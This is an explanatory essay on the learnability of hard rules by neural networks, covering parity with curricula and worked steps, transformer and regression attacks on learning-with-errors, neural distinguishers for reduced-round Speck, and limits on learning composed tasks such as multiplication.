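Daniely and Malach ran a much smaller experiment, in which a network with 512 hidden neurons predicted whether the sum of three handwritten digits was odd or even. It reached almost 80 percent accuracy, while linear methods barely beat chance. The digits were random, without the deliberate leak, so the experiment compares networks with linear methods but doesn't test the effect of the leak. The result still contrasts with that of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, whose network failed completely on the parity of three images of lines.

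A *curriculum*, which starts training on easier inputs, can reveal the relevant bits in a similar way. Abbe and colleagues cite two studies that used parities to show the advantage of a curriculum over standard training. Suppose the label is the parity of 50 unknown bits out of 100, and each bit in the early training inputs is 1 only one percent of the time and 0 otherwise. The label is then 1 about 69 percent of the time when a given relevant bit is 1, but only about 32 percent of the time when a given irrelevant bit is 1. In some 5,000 inputs, each bit is 1 about 50 times, which is enough to separate the two groups. With uniform inputs, both percentages are exactly 50, and there are about $2^{96}$ candidate sets of bits to search.

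### Labels for the partial results

A teacher can also keep the inputs unchanged and supply intermediate steps of the computation. In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) use the parity of an unknown half of the input bits. They pair up the relevant bits and write down the parity of each pair, then pair up those results and repeat until one bit, the answer, remains. The network trains on the input followed by this sequence. During training it sees the correct earlier results when it predicts the next one (*teacher forcing*), but at test time it has to use its own predictions.

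With 128 input bits, 64 of them relevant, there are about $2^{124}$ candidate sets, far more than a run of $2^{89}$ operations could search. The written-out computation has 63 steps, each the parity of two earlier entries. At most 190 entries come before any step, so each step has at most 17,955 possible pairs, or about 1.1 million across all steps. A learner that has access only to averages can easily find the right pair at every step.

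Mistakes can accumulate when the network uses its own earlier answers, but Wies and colleagues prove that the final error rate is at most the sum of the error rates of the intermediate steps under teacher forcing. With 63 intermediate steps and an error rate of 0.1 percent on each, the final answer is wrong at most 6.3 percent of the time. For a simple recurrent network, they also prove that the number of training steps needed is polynomial in the number of input bits.

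The experiments used a Transformer the size of BERT-base, an early language model, on inputs of 8 to 256 bits. The model learned the 32-bit task easily when given the partial results, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million training steps. There are about 600 million candidate sets at 32 bits, so a frontier compute budget could be enough to learn the task even without partial results. They matter more at 128 bits, where the search is infeasible but the list of partial results is only four times as long.

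The argument extends beyond parity to any function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. Such a function breaks down into polynomially many elementary logical operations, and Wies and colleagues prove that a network can learn it efficiently if the training data include the result of every operation. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions are impossible for any efficient algorithm to learn from inputs and final answers alone. Partial results can therefore make a function efficiently learnable even when a hardness result rules out every efficient algorithm that lacks them. How few partial results are enough is an open question. For parity, the number of partial results grows in proportion to the size of the input.

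*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves a similar result for a one-layer Transformer. If the loss includes the partial parities and training uses teacher forcing, the model learns parity in a single gradient update. Without teacher forcing, the model has to generate the whole chain itself during training, but it still learns efficiently if it can use extra data to check the intermediate steps.

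### Reinforcement learning when worked solutions are rare

Real training data won't include the steps for every problem. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) mix two kinds of full-parity examples. A fraction $p$ of the examples show the running parity after each bit, and the rest give only the final answer. They first train the model to predict the next token on this mixture, then use reinforcement learning to reward responses that end in the right answer.

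Their main experiment used 50 bits and $p = 0.25$. After about 10 million examples of next-token prediction, the model still did no better than chance when it gave its most likely response. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy to 100 percent with a tiny fraction as many examples, while its responses grew from one token to 50.

The model had in fact learned the long method during the first stage. When the researchers sampled responses at random instead of taking the likeliest one, it wrote out the steps about a quarter of the time and got those answers right. The rest of the time it guessed, and half of the guesses were correct. Its most likely response was nevertheless a short guess, for the following reason:

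1. A long solution begins with the first input bit, because the running parity after one bit is that bit.
2. Half of the short answers happen to equal the first bit too.
3. So among responses that begin with the first bit, long ones have weight $p$ and short ones have weight $(1-p)/2$.
4. The model continues past the first token only if $p > (1-p)/2$, which means $p > 1/3$.

Rewarding correct answers keeps all the long responses and half of the short ones, so each round of training on the rewarded responses doubles the odds of a long response. The table shows how many rounds it takes to pass one third:

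| Share of worked solutions | Accuracy when sampling, before reinforcement learning | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 62.5% | 1 |
| 5% | 52.5% | 4 |
| 0.1% | 50.05% | 9 |
| One in a million | 50.00005% | 19 |

The last row assumes that each round includes enough samples to contain some long responses. One algorithm that Tsilivis and colleagues tested used 3,200 samples per round. If only one response in a million were long, such a round would usually contain none, and training would have nothing to amplify. The first stage also has to include enough worked solutions for the model to learn the method. For a simplified linear model, they prove that the total amount of training needed stays polynomial in the number of bits as long as the share of worked solutions shrinks no faster than some fixed inverse power of that number.

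Reinforcement learning depends on the worked solutions here. A reward for the right final answer carries the same information as an ordinary label, so it wouldn't by itself make the parity easier to learn. When reinforcement learning started too early, the responses grew longer but the model sometimes failed to learn the task. Multiplication also depended on worked solutions. A small Transformer learned to multiply two five-digit numbers when a quarter of its training examples showed the working. With seven-digit numbers and working in only a tenth of the examples, it failed to learn from the worked examples in all three attempts, and reinforcement learning could not help.

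Tsilivis and colleagues also fine-tuned the open language model Llama 3.2 3B on school mathematics problems, keeping the worked solution in only five percent of the examples. Reinforcement learning quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model trained on worked solutions for every problem. Accuracy then rose further, and the later responses no longer resembled the training solutions, probably because the model was drawing on its pre-training. This is weaker evidence than the parity experiment, because nobody knows how many similar worked solutions Llama had already seen.

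### Which of these changes occur in frontier training

A frontier run is unlikely to imitate Gaussian elimination, and it usually starts from continuous random weights, not from weights of exactly +1 and −1. The theorems about random starting weights don't cover fine-tuning, because it starts from a network that has already learned a great deal.

Text is very different from uniformly random bits. It mixes easy and hard cases of the same task, such as sums of two-digit and ten-digit numbers, and the easy cases may reveal which parts of the input matter. Whether they do depends on the rule, so neither the bound for uniform inputs nor the result for inputs that leak the relevant bits is enough to determine how hard rules are to learn from text in general.

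Worked solutions are probably the most important difference. Tsilivis and colleagues assume that internet-scale data contain correct but perhaps rare demonstrations of hard tasks. They consider this assumption natural but did not measure how often such demonstrations occur. The assumption is plausible for arithmetic, proofs and computer programs, where people often write out the steps. Developers such as DeepSeek-AI also apply reinforcement learning after pre-training, which amplifies rare worked solutions.

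Worked examples can be a small share of a very large corpus and still be enough to teach parity. If one token in a million of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion belonged to a worked example of the 128-bit parity, and each example took 191 tokens, the corpus would contain about 170,000 examples. Gradient descent needs on the order of a few hundred, ignoring constant factors, to find the right pair among 190 entries, so the data would be ample if the other text didn't interfere.

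No such help would be available for a randomly chosen secret parity, since nobody has published its partial results. For a condition that people routinely check in writing, the relevant difficulty is that of learning the individual steps, which can be far below the bound for learning from final answers alone.

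## Transformers trained on the learning-with-errors problem

An encryption key, like a training run, has one fixed size, so cryptographers can't rely on growth rates alone. They also estimate how many operations the best known attack would take for the exact parameters in use, which is called *concrete security*. Since 2022, researchers have trained transformers on learning with errors, one of the problems behind modern encryption, so we can compare measurements with these estimates.

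In that problem, *learning with errors* (LWE), there is a secret list $s$ of $n$ whole numbers. The learner sees random lists $a$, each with an answer $b$. To get $b$, multiply $a$ and $s$ entry by entry, add up the products, add a small random error, and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number $q$, the *modulus*. Here are three equations with $n = 4$, $q = 17$ and the secret $(1, 0, 1, 0)$:

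| List $a$ | Sum $a \cdot s$ | Remainder | Error | Answer $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 12, 9, 3 | 14 | 14 | +1 | 15 |
| 11, 2, 13, 6 | 24 | 7 | +1 | 8 |
| 15, 15, 3, 8 | 18 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The learner sees only the first and last columns, but it can easily test a guess at the secret. The right secret gives small errors of +1, +1 and −1 on the three answers, while the wrong guess $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ gives errors of −2, −5 and +4, which look random.

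The errors and the modulus together make the secret hard to find. Gaussian elimination would solve the equations if there were no errors, and ordinary linear regression would solve them if there were no modulus. When $q = 2$, the problem is a noisy version of parity. Whether $q$ is 2 or larger, a nearly correct guess does not help find the correct one.

### From a belief to a number of operations

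The theoretical argument that LWE is hard relies on *lattices*. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors, and finding its shortest nonzero vector is famously hard. According to *SALSA* (Wenger, Chen and colleagues, 2022), Oded Regev showed that LWE is at least as hard as solving certain lattice problems on a quantum computer, and later work extended this kind of result to ordinary computers. The best known exact algorithms for finding the shortest vector take time exponential in $n$.

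That is still a statement about growth. To get a number, standards committees fix $n$ and then choose a modulus small enough that every known attack should take at least $2^{128}$ operations, according to *SALSA VERDE* (Li, Wenger and colleagues, 2023). A smaller modulus makes LWE harder. Programs called lattice estimators calculate the operation count from the dimension, the modulus and the types of secret and error. The count has no hidden constant, so it can be compared directly with a training budget. A frontier training run uses $2^{89}$ operations, and $2^{128}$ is about 550 billion times that.

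A concrete estimate covers only the attacks someone has put into it. Bassotto, Franch and colleagues (2025), in *NOMOD*, recovered a secret of 512 entries, six of them nonzero, in 40 hours on 16 processors. The estimator gave $2^{105.7}$ operations for a standard lattice attack on that secret, well beyond a frontier compute budget. But only about $2^{56}$ secrets of that type have six nonzero entries, so trying them all would take far fewer operations than the estimate. A concrete estimate is therefore an upper limit on the work needed to break a scheme, but people treat it as a lower limit because nobody has found a better attack.

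### A model that has only begun to learn

SALSA, an attack by Wenger and colleagues, trains a transformer on equations that share one secret, with $a$ as the input and $b$ as the output. When the secret's entries could be any number up to $q$, the transformers learned the task properly only for secrets with one entry or, with small moduli, two. With binary secrets, made only of zeros and ones, they learned it for up to about eight entries.

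Wenger and colleagues therefore tried to extract the secret before the model had become accurate. One of their tests adds a random number to the $i$-th entry of $a$ and checks whether the model's answer changes. If it hardly does, bit $i$ of the secret is probably 0. Another test gives the model a list that is zero except for one large entry and checks whether the output is large. Repeating either test for every entry produces a complete guess at the secret, which they check against the original equations. With $q = 251$ and typical errors of about 3, the differences between the two sides of the equations have a standard deviation of about 3 if the guess is correct and about 72 if it is wrong.

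The first of these tests can work once 30 percent of the model's answers fall within a tenth of $q$ of the right one, compared with 20 percent by chance. In training, the loss stayed flat for a long time, as it did for parity, and then started to fall. The secret could usually be recovered within an epoch or two of that point, while the model was still inaccurate. This is a concern for a safety argument, because someone who looked only at the model's accuracy would have concluded that it had learned almost nothing.

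SALSA recovered only very sparse secrets, with three nonzero bits at dimensions up to 128 and four at dimensions 30 and 50. It used between $2^{21}$ and $2^{26}$ equations, and the runs took between one hour and three days on two GPUs. There are only 341,376 ways to place three ones among 128 positions, so trying every secret would have been much quicker than training the model, which needed about five million equations. The equations also came from a more structured variant called ring-LWE, which may have helped the model. Wenger and colleagues did not claim that SALSA was faster than classical attacks.

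One side experiment mattered more than the main result. With every entry of $a$ kept below a bound between one third and two thirds of $q$, the same kind of model recovered 50-bit secrets with up to 15 nonzero bits, instead of four.

### Shrinking the numbers first

An attacker can't choose the numbers in somebody else's equations, but can add and subtract the equations. In the example above, adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives the list $(1, -1, 2, 1)$ with the answer 6. The correct answer for that list is 3, so the error has grown from 1 to 3, but the entries are now small.

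Small entries help because the sum rarely passes $q$ and wraps around, so the problem looks more like ordinary regression. A nearly correct guess also gives nearly correct answers, a hint that is missing when the entries are uniformly random.

*SALSA PICANTE* (Li, Malhou and colleagues, 2023) starts from $4n$ equations, or 1,400 at dimension 350, and repeatedly draws random subsets of them. It then uses BKZ, a standard algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, to search each subset for combinations with small entries. This yields about four million new equations with the same secret, and the transformer trains on those.

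VERDE, an attack that Li, Wenger and colleagues published the same year, made the preprocessing 45 times faster in one setting. It also handles *ternary* secrets, whose entries are −1, 0 or 1. For secrets drawn from a narrow bell curve, it finds which entries are nonzero but doesn't yet recover their values. The table shows some of the largest binary secrets from each stage.

| Attack | Dimension | $\log_2 q$ | Nonzero bits | Possible secrets |
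|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALSA (2022) | 128 | 8 | 3 | $2^{18}$ |
| PICANTE (2023) | 350 | 32 | 60 | $2^{227}$ |
| VERDE (2023) | 512 | 41 | 63 | $2^{271}$ |
| VERDE (2023) | 256 | 12 | 8 | $2^{49}$ |

PICANTE found one secret among $2^{227}$ in about 250 hours, whereas a frontier run could rule out only about $2^{86}$ candidates for parity, so the number of candidates is not a useful guide to this problem once the data have changed. But the modulus in the PICANTE row is very large, which makes lattice reduction easy. With a small modulus, as in the last row, the weight drops back to 8.

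Li and colleagues found a simple rule behind these numbers. They counted how many training equations needed no wraparound, and at dimension 256 the attack succeeded when the share exceeded about 67 percent. If the entries of $a$ have standard deviation $\sigma_a$, then:

1. With $h$ nonzero bits in the secret, the sum has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{h}\,\sigma_a$.
2. About 68 percent of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of its centre, so roughly the required share avoids wrapping if $\sqrt{h}\,\sigma_a \le q/2$.
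3. Uniformly random entries have $\sigma_a = q/\sqrt{12}$, which gives $h \le 3$.
4. If preprocessing shrinks the entries to a fraction $\alpha$ of their original spread, the limit becomes $h \le 3/\alpha^2$.

Step 3 matches SALSA's main result almost exactly, and step 4 correctly predicts that VERDE recovers more nonzero bits as $\alpha$ falls. At dimension 512, seven days of preprocessing reduced $\alpha$ to 0.52, and the attack recovered 20 nonzero bits. After 35 days, $\alpha$ was 0.32 and the attack recovered 63. The formula predicts 11 and 29, about half the actual numbers. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to preprocessing making some secrets easier to recover than others of the same weight.

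### How much of this was the transformer?

VERDE's training at dimension 512 took 17.5 hours on one GPU. The preprocessing took 840 hours on each of roughly 3,900 processor cores, or over three million core-hours, and its quality largely determined which secrets the model could find.

The clearest test of whether the transformer is needed is to attack the problem without a neural network. *The Cool and the Cruel* (Nolte, Malhou et al., 2024) does this by using the fact that lattice reduction shrinks some columns of the data much more than others. The first columns stay almost as random as before, and the paper calls the secret bits in those positions *cruel* and the rest *cool*. The attack guesses the cruel bits by brute force and then recovers the cool ones with simple statistics.

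Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2025), in *TAPAS*, published five large sets of preprocessed equations and ran both attacks on them. The last two columns give the highest number of nonzero bits recovered from a binary secret:

| Dimension | $\log_2 q$ | Cruel positions | Transformer | Cool and Cruel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 20 | 37 | 33 | 22 |
| 512 | 12 | 411 | 6 | 6 |
| 512 | 28 | 225 | 9 | 12 |
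| 512 | 41 | 69 | 63 | 60 |
| 1,024 | 26 | 750 | 5 | 6 |

The transformer was clearly ahead in the first row and about level or slightly behind elsewhere. These figures overstate how well both attacks work on random secrets, because Saxena and colleagues tested only secrets with three or four ones in the cruel positions, the range that earlier attacks could handle. At dimension 512 with $\log_2 q = 41$, a random secret with 63 ones would have four or fewer in those positions only about one time in twenty, but an encryption scheme that fails for that share of keys is still unsafe.

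Preparing the first dataset took 40 million processor-hours, while training took at most three days on one GPU. The dataset contains 400 million equations, a hundred times as many as VERDE used, yet the transformer's best result at that setting was the same 33 bits. But 40 million processor-hours is only around $2^{68}$ clock cycles, a tiny fraction of the compute used in a frontier training run.

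The NoMod attack of Bassotto and colleagues replaces the transformer with linear regression. It treats every equation that wrapped around the modulus as an outlier and uses a regression method that gives outliers little weight. Rounding the fitted coefficients gives the secret. With SALSA's parameters at dimension 50, NoMod recovered a secret with 25 ones in 42 seconds, whereas SALSA took 50 hours to recover a secret with four ones. At dimension 350 with PICANTE's modulus, NoMod recovered a secret with 175 ones, half of its bits, in 17.5 hours.

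The result against VERDE was closer. At dimension 256 and $\log_2 q = 20$, NoMod recovered binary secrets with up to 31 ones, compared with 33 for VERDE, using about one percent of the processor time. At dimension 350 and $\log_2 q = 27$, NoMod reached 28 ones and VERDE reached 36. Bassotto and colleagues attribute the gap to their much smaller preprocessing budget, but their figures show that both attacks had shrunk the entries by the same factor, 0.38. In all four settings they compared, VERDE did at least as well on binary secrets, using data that were no better reduced. The transformer may therefore help a little, though VERDE also had seven to ten times as many equations to train on.

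Benchmarks from 2025 ranked Cool and Cruel ahead of SALSA, and both ahead of the *primal* attack, a long-established lattice method. Classical cryptographers have disputed this comparison. Karenin, Kirshanova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cool + Cruel = Dual, and New Benchmarks for Sparse LWE* that Cool and Cruel is a version of a lattice attack published in 2017. In a talk on that work, *Cool + Cruel = Dual*, Kirshanova adds that a variant of the primal attack takes about as long as Cool and Cruel and needs fewer equations. If so, the transformers mostly matched what lattice methods could already do.

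The machine-learning attacks are still improving, however. *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (2026) reports recovering heavier secrets than earlier attacks did, and exceeding their limit of three ones among the cruel positions. Part of the gain comes from training the model on the same data repeatedly. The paper also fits an empirical scaling law that relates success to the amount of data and the number of repetitions, which may make it possible to extrapolate these attacks more reliably.

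### Parity with noise

*Learning parity with noise* is the parity problem with each label wrong with a fixed probability below one half. Here a plain neural network has done relatively well. Jiang, Wen and Chen (2023), in *Practically Solving LPN in High Noise Regimes Faster Using Neural Networks*, trained networks with two layers and compared them with a classical method. That method draws as many examples as there are bits, hopes that all of them are correct, solves for the secret by Gaussian elimination and tests the result. These are the times for 20 bits:

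| Wrong labels | Network, one GPU | Guessing and elimination, 64 cores |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 39 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 49% | 197 seconds | 22 seconds |
| 49.5% | 323 seconds | 312 seconds |
| 49.8% | 730 seconds | 6,407 seconds |

Noise slows the classical method in two ways. Between the first row and the last, the chance that all 20 examples are correct falls from about 1 in 27,000 to 1 in a million, and testing each solution takes far more data. The network already averages over many examples, so noise slows it less. At 30 bits, where the network of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had done no better than chance, one of these networks reached 80 percent accuracy in 26 minutes with 49 percent of the labels wrong. A failure to learn at some size can therefore be due more to the training setup than to the size.

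For 26 bits and 49.8 percent noise, the network took 66 minutes on eight GPUs, while an earlier experiment with the classical method took 3.12 days on 64 cores. But the classical method is a weak baseline, and Jiang and colleagues say that they didn't compare the network with more sophisticated decoding algorithms. One of these, the Walsh–Hadamard transform, computes the correlation of the labels with all $2^{26}$ parities at once. That takes about 1.7 billion additions, or a few seconds after the data is read in.

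They also attacked a 125-bit problem in which a quarter of the labels were wrong. As with PICANTE, a classical algorithm did the first part, combining 12 billion examples until only 26 bits remained. Combining examples compounds the noise, so the share of wrong labels rose to 49.8 percent. The attack used two rounds of this, each finished by a network, and then a final classical step. It took about three and a half hours instead of 4.22 days.

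### How far away deployed encryption is

CRYSTALS-Kyber, which the US standards institute NIST has adopted for key exchange, uses a structured form of LWE with 512, 768 or 1,024 secret entries and a modulus of 3,329. The attacks have reached that dimension and that modulus, but only for secrets that are almost entirely zero. According to Saxena and colleagues, Kyber's secret entries follow a binomial distribution from −3 to 3, so about 69 percent are nonzero. *Homomorphic encryption*, which allows computation on encrypted data, often uses ternary secrets. The figures for it below are for secrets in which all three values are equally likely.

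| Setting | Dimension | $\log_2 q$ | Nonzero entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest version of Kyber | 512 | 12 | about 350 |
| Recovered in the TAPAS baselines | 512 | 12 | 6 or 7 |
| Homomorphic encryption standard | 1,024 | 25 to 27 | about 680 |
| Recovered in the TAPAS baselines | 1,024 | 26 | 5 or 6 |

Under the rule $h \le 3/\alpha^2$, a secret with 350 nonzero entries would require preprocessing that shrinks the numbers to about 9 percent of their original spread, even if all those entries were ones. Saxena and colleagues reduced the spread only to 90 percent at dimension 512 and Kyber's modulus. The attacker would also start with too few equations, since a key for the smallest version of Kyber provides 768 and PICANTE's method requires 2,048.

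Some proposals for homomorphic encryption have a smaller margin of safety because they use sparse secrets to save computation. In one scheme, HEAAN, the secret has only 64 nonzero entries out of 32,768. VERDE has recovered secrets with nearly that many ones, but only at dimension 512. Li and colleagues conclude that small, sparse secrets are weak, but do not claim that the NIST standards are.

These results didn't affect the hardness assumption, which concerns only how difficulty grows with problem size. Yet the secrets within reach went from three nonzero bits to 60 in about a year, mostly because someone rearranged the data. Anyone who had inferred a safe size from the SALSA results in 2022 would have been wrong by 2023. Longer keys can allow for steady growth in computing power, but it is hard to predict when someone will think of a better attack.

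For the safety argument, the result without preprocessing is probably the better guide. Pre-training doesn't apply lattice reduction to its data, so a model would see a rule of this kind scattered through a corpus in raw form, where transformers learned rules with only three or four nonzero bits. Those runs were small, and a frontier run would presumably get further. If it were limited to $2^{86}$ candidates, as it was for parity, it would stop at about 13 nonzero bits out of 512. That limit would not hold for data that happened to contain mostly small numbers, because such data would already be in the form that preprocessing produces.

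## Reduced ciphers and composed tasks: learning part of a hard rule

The transformers used to attack learning with errors revealed the secret while most of their answers were still wrong. A network can do something useful or harmful without reaching the stated degree of success that a hardness theorem rules out.

Partial success takes different forms. For a rule with yes-or-no answers, a network might:

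- answer correctly on an easy 2 percent of the inputs and guess on the rest;
- lean slightly towards the right answer on every input, and so be right 51 percent of the time;
- learn nothing in nearly every training run, but learn the whole rule in one run out of a million.

The network that is reliable only on easy inputs and the network that leans slightly toward the right answer both score 51 percent on a test, an advantage of 0.02. But anyone who can choose the inputs can get reliable answers from the first network by using the easy ones, while the second network is useful only to someone who pools thousands of its answers.

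Most theorems bound the average advantage, so they don't distinguish between these two networks. The parity bounds exclude both, because they rule out any advantage above about twice the tolerance. They still allow a network to succeed on a very small set of easy inputs, such as one input in 10,000 at a tolerance of $2^{-13}$, even if it is perfect on that set. Theorems that rule out only low error, such as the one by Chen, Gollakota and colleagues for targets with two hidden layers, allow both networks.

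Whether success in only some training runs counts as learning depends on a probability threshold, which many definitions set arbitrarily. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) defines weak learning as beating the constant answer 0 by at least $d^{-C}$ with probability 9/10, for some constant $C$ and all sufficiently large input sizes $d$. Under this definition, a rule can be "not weakly learnable" even if a network learns it perfectly in half of its training runs.

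Their main theorem is more informative, because it bounds the probability itself. Like the earlier argument about fixed sparse parities, it relies on ordinary networks treating all input positions alike at the start. For $T$ steps of noisy gradient descent with learning rate $\gamma$, gradients clipped to length $R$ and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$\Pr[\text{squared error improves by } \epsilon] \;\le\; \frac{\gamma R\sqrt{T a}}{2\sigma} + \frac{a}{\epsilon}.$$

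The *alignment* $a$ is the highest average squared correlation that any single function can have with all the rearranged versions of the target. For a parity of 50 bits out of 100, it is about $10^{-29}$. With 350,000 steps and noise as large as the largest update ($\sigma = \gamma R$), fewer than one run in a trillion would improve on guessing by even a millionth. If the noise is a million times smaller, that limit rises to one run in a million. If it is a trillion times smaller, the theorem rules out almost nothing. The theorem also assumes gradients averaged over all possible inputs.

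### A cipher with rounds removed

Ciphers are useful for studying partial learning because their designers can make the task harder one step at a time. Speck32/64, which the US National Security Agency published in 2013, encrypts a 32-bit block with a 64-bit key. It repeats a simple scrambling step, called a *round*, 22 times. Each round adds the two halves of the block, rotates some bits and mixes in 16 bits derived from the key.

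In 2019 the cryptographer Aron Gohr trained networks on versions of the cipher with fewer rounds. Each network was given two encrypted blocks and predicted whether the original messages differed in one particular bit or were unrelated. *A Deeper Look at Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis* (Benamira, Gerault and colleagues, 2021) reports his results next to those of a classical method, which looks up how often each difference between encrypted blocks occurs. The last column gives 1 divided by the square of the network's advantage, an estimate of how many pairs it takes to detect that advantage.

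| Rounds | Classical accuracy | Network accuracy | Network advantage | Pairs to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.1% | 92.9% | 0.858 | 1 or 2 |
| 6 | 75.8% | 78.8% | 0.576 | 3 |
| 7 | 59.1% | 61.6% | 0.232 | 19 |
| 8 | 51.2% | 51.4% | 0.028 | 1,300 |

Adding a sixth round divides the advantage by 1.5, a seventh by 2.5 and an eighth by about 8. Extrapolating from five and six rounds would have predicted an advantage of 0.26 at eight rounds, nine times the actual value. As with sparse parity, results on small problems made larger ones look easier than they were. No theorem predicts these numbers, and researchers believe that all 22 rounds together look random because attacks on them have failed.

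### What 51 percent is worth

An accuracy of 51.4 percent sounds useless, but an attacker can use it to find the key:

1. Collect encrypted pairs whose messages have the chosen difference.
2. Guess the 16 key bits of the last round and undo that round.
3. If the guess is right, the pairs now look like the output of a cipher with one round fewer, and the network's scores lean upwards. If it is wrong, they look random.
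4. Add up the scores over many pairs and keep the guesses with the highest totals.

If the network's errors were independent, a majority vote over 10,000 pairs at eight rounds would be correct about 99.7 percent of the time. Gohr's attack on 11 rounds had an estimated computational complexity of $2^{38}$, compared with $2^{46}$ for the best earlier attack. His network had only about 100,000 parameters.

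Later attacks cover more rounds than the network itself. *Improving Differential-Neural Cryptanalysis* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2024) attacks 13 rounds with an eight-round network. A classical method covers three rounds before the network's eight, the first round requires no extra work, and the attacker guesses the key of the last one. The attack works on half of all keys and succeeded in 34 percent of trials, with a complexity of about $2^{45}$. The least complex classical attack that the paper lists for 13 rounds has a complexity of about $2^{50}$ and succeeds more often. At 14 rounds the network no longer reduces the work, and the full cipher has eight more rounds.

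Zhang and colleagues also gave the network 16 pairs at a time, which raised accuracy to about 90 percent at seven rounds and 59 percent at eight. At nine rounds, accuracy was 50.5 percent. A test on a million inputs has a random error of about 0.05 percentage points, so even 50.5 percent is detectably better than guessing.

The networks for eight and nine rounds had to be trained on easier versions of the task first. For nine rounds, Zhang and colleagues took a trained eight-round network and retrained it on five-round encryption, with a starting difference that often arises four rounds into the real task, and then on the full nine rounds. *Rethinking Learning-based Symmetric Cryptanalysis* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also reports nine rounds and calls it a record, but Zhang and colleagues had published a nine-round result the year before, so the claim may refer to a different setting.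 The paper also proves that a broad class of traditional distinguishers is learnable in sub-exponential time. This is again a result about how difficulty grows, and it gives an upper bound.

Making the network deeper hasn't helped much. *SoK* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2024), a survey of five years of this research, describes an experiment in which a network with one main block did about as well as Gohr's with ten, at both seven and eight rounds. It also reports severe methodological problems in some of the peer-reviewed papers, so small improvements in this field deserve some suspicion.

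### Easy pairs and hard pairs

Gohr's accuracies are consistent with either strong predictions on a few pairs or slightly better-than-chance predictions on all of them. Benamira and colleagues found a good deal of the former. Pairs that scored high at five rounds often shared a recognizable pattern of differences two rounds earlier. The researchers built a classical method that partly undoes the last round and looks up the differences there. It matched the network's accuracy for five to seven rounds and ran faster. The network had learned to use a weakness that cryptographers weren't using, but they could exploit it without a network once they had identified it.

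Learning the easy pairs doesn't necessarily help a network with the rest. A project at the Technical University of Darmstadt trained networks on easier, pre-filtered pairs from eight- and nine-round Speck, then gradually moved to unfiltered ones. According to HKHLR's *Exploring Future Directions of Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis*, a summary from the computing centre that hosts the project, the early gains had mostly disappeared by the end of training. At nine rounds, they vanished when the filter was removed. A curriculum that makes parity easy to learn can therefore fail on a cipher, perhaps because the easy pairs contain little information about the hard ones.

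### Tasks built from several steps

Language models often face rules that consist of several simple operations in a row, and a model can learn the individual steps without learning to combine them. *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues, 2024) introduces tasks designed to measure this. In one, called PEN, the model jumps through a list of words. Each jump goes to the word that begins with the last two characters of the current one, and the model writes down the right-hand neighbour of every word it lands on. The neighbours also contain false matches among themselves, to mislead a model that looks for matches there.

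They trained a language model of 150 million parameters from scratch on PEN together with simpler tasks, such as copying a list or following the jumps without reporting neighbours. The simpler tasks contained every operation that PEN needs, and the model learned all of them perfectly. But PEN itself took about a million examples, roughly ten times as many as all the simpler tasks combined. Leaving the simpler tasks out of training made little difference, so the model was apparently not reusing what it learned from them. The overall result was the same for three other tasks: a second new task, a problem about sums of non-adjacent numbers, and multiplication.

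Two comparisons suggest that the problem lay in the training method. A smaller model, with 28 million parameters and extra training signals for the intermediate steps, learned PEN from 300,000 examples, while the larger model scored zero with that many. A search procedure with 121 adjustable settings and the basic operations built in needed one example.

Thomm and colleagues also prompted GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro, leading models at the time. Neither solved any PEN problems without writing code, even with worked examples. But GPT-4 chose the right next step up to 41 percent of the time when the researchers removed the false matches. If steps succeed independently at that rate, a model would get ten steps in a row right about once in 7,400 attempts, so it could learn a good deal of the task and still score zero on a small test. OpenAI's o1-preview, a newer model that reasons at length before answering,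 reached 70 percent with a description of the procedure and written steps.

The paper supports its experiments with a theorem that there are series of datasets on which networks that memorize their examples need vastly more data than an ideal learner. The theorem's datasets are purpose-built, and it applies "from an unknown size onwards", so it doesn't imply that PEN is out of reach at any particular size. A million examples were enough to learn PEN.

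Thomm and colleagues took two of their tasks from *Faith and Fate* (2023), in which Dziri and colleagues tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles and the sum problem. The 2023 experiments covered prompting, training on questions and answers, and training on written-out steps. According to Thomm and colleagues, the models generalized poorly to multiplication problems with more steps, or more parallel parts, than those in training.

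*Faith and Fate* also derives how errors accumulate over steps run in sequence or in parallel. If each of 30 independent steps is right 90 percent of the time, the whole calculation is right 4 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step it is right 74 percent of the time, and at 99.99 percent almost always. At any fixed error rate above zero, a long enough chain is almost certain to fail. But a given task has a fixed number of steps, and further training can reduce the error rate, so the argument doesn't set a permanent limit on that task.

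### Multiplication without written steps

In 2025, multiplying two four-digit numbers was still a standard example of a task at which transformers fail. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to give the answer directly. Fewer than 1 percent of its answers were right, and a network with six times as many layers did no better.

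The model had learned much more than this score suggests. It wrote the eight digits of the answer starting from the last one, so the digits can be numbered from right to left:

| Digit of the answer, from the right | Products of digits that affect it | Learned in direct training? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | early |
| 2 | 3 | early |
| 3 | 6 | later |
| 4 to 7 | 10 to 16 | never |
| 8 | 16 | early |

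The leftmost digit depends on every product in principle, but the leading digits of the two numbers mostly determine it. The model therefore got four of the eight digits right and failed on the middle four. Guessing those four would give a correct answer about once in 10,000 attempts.

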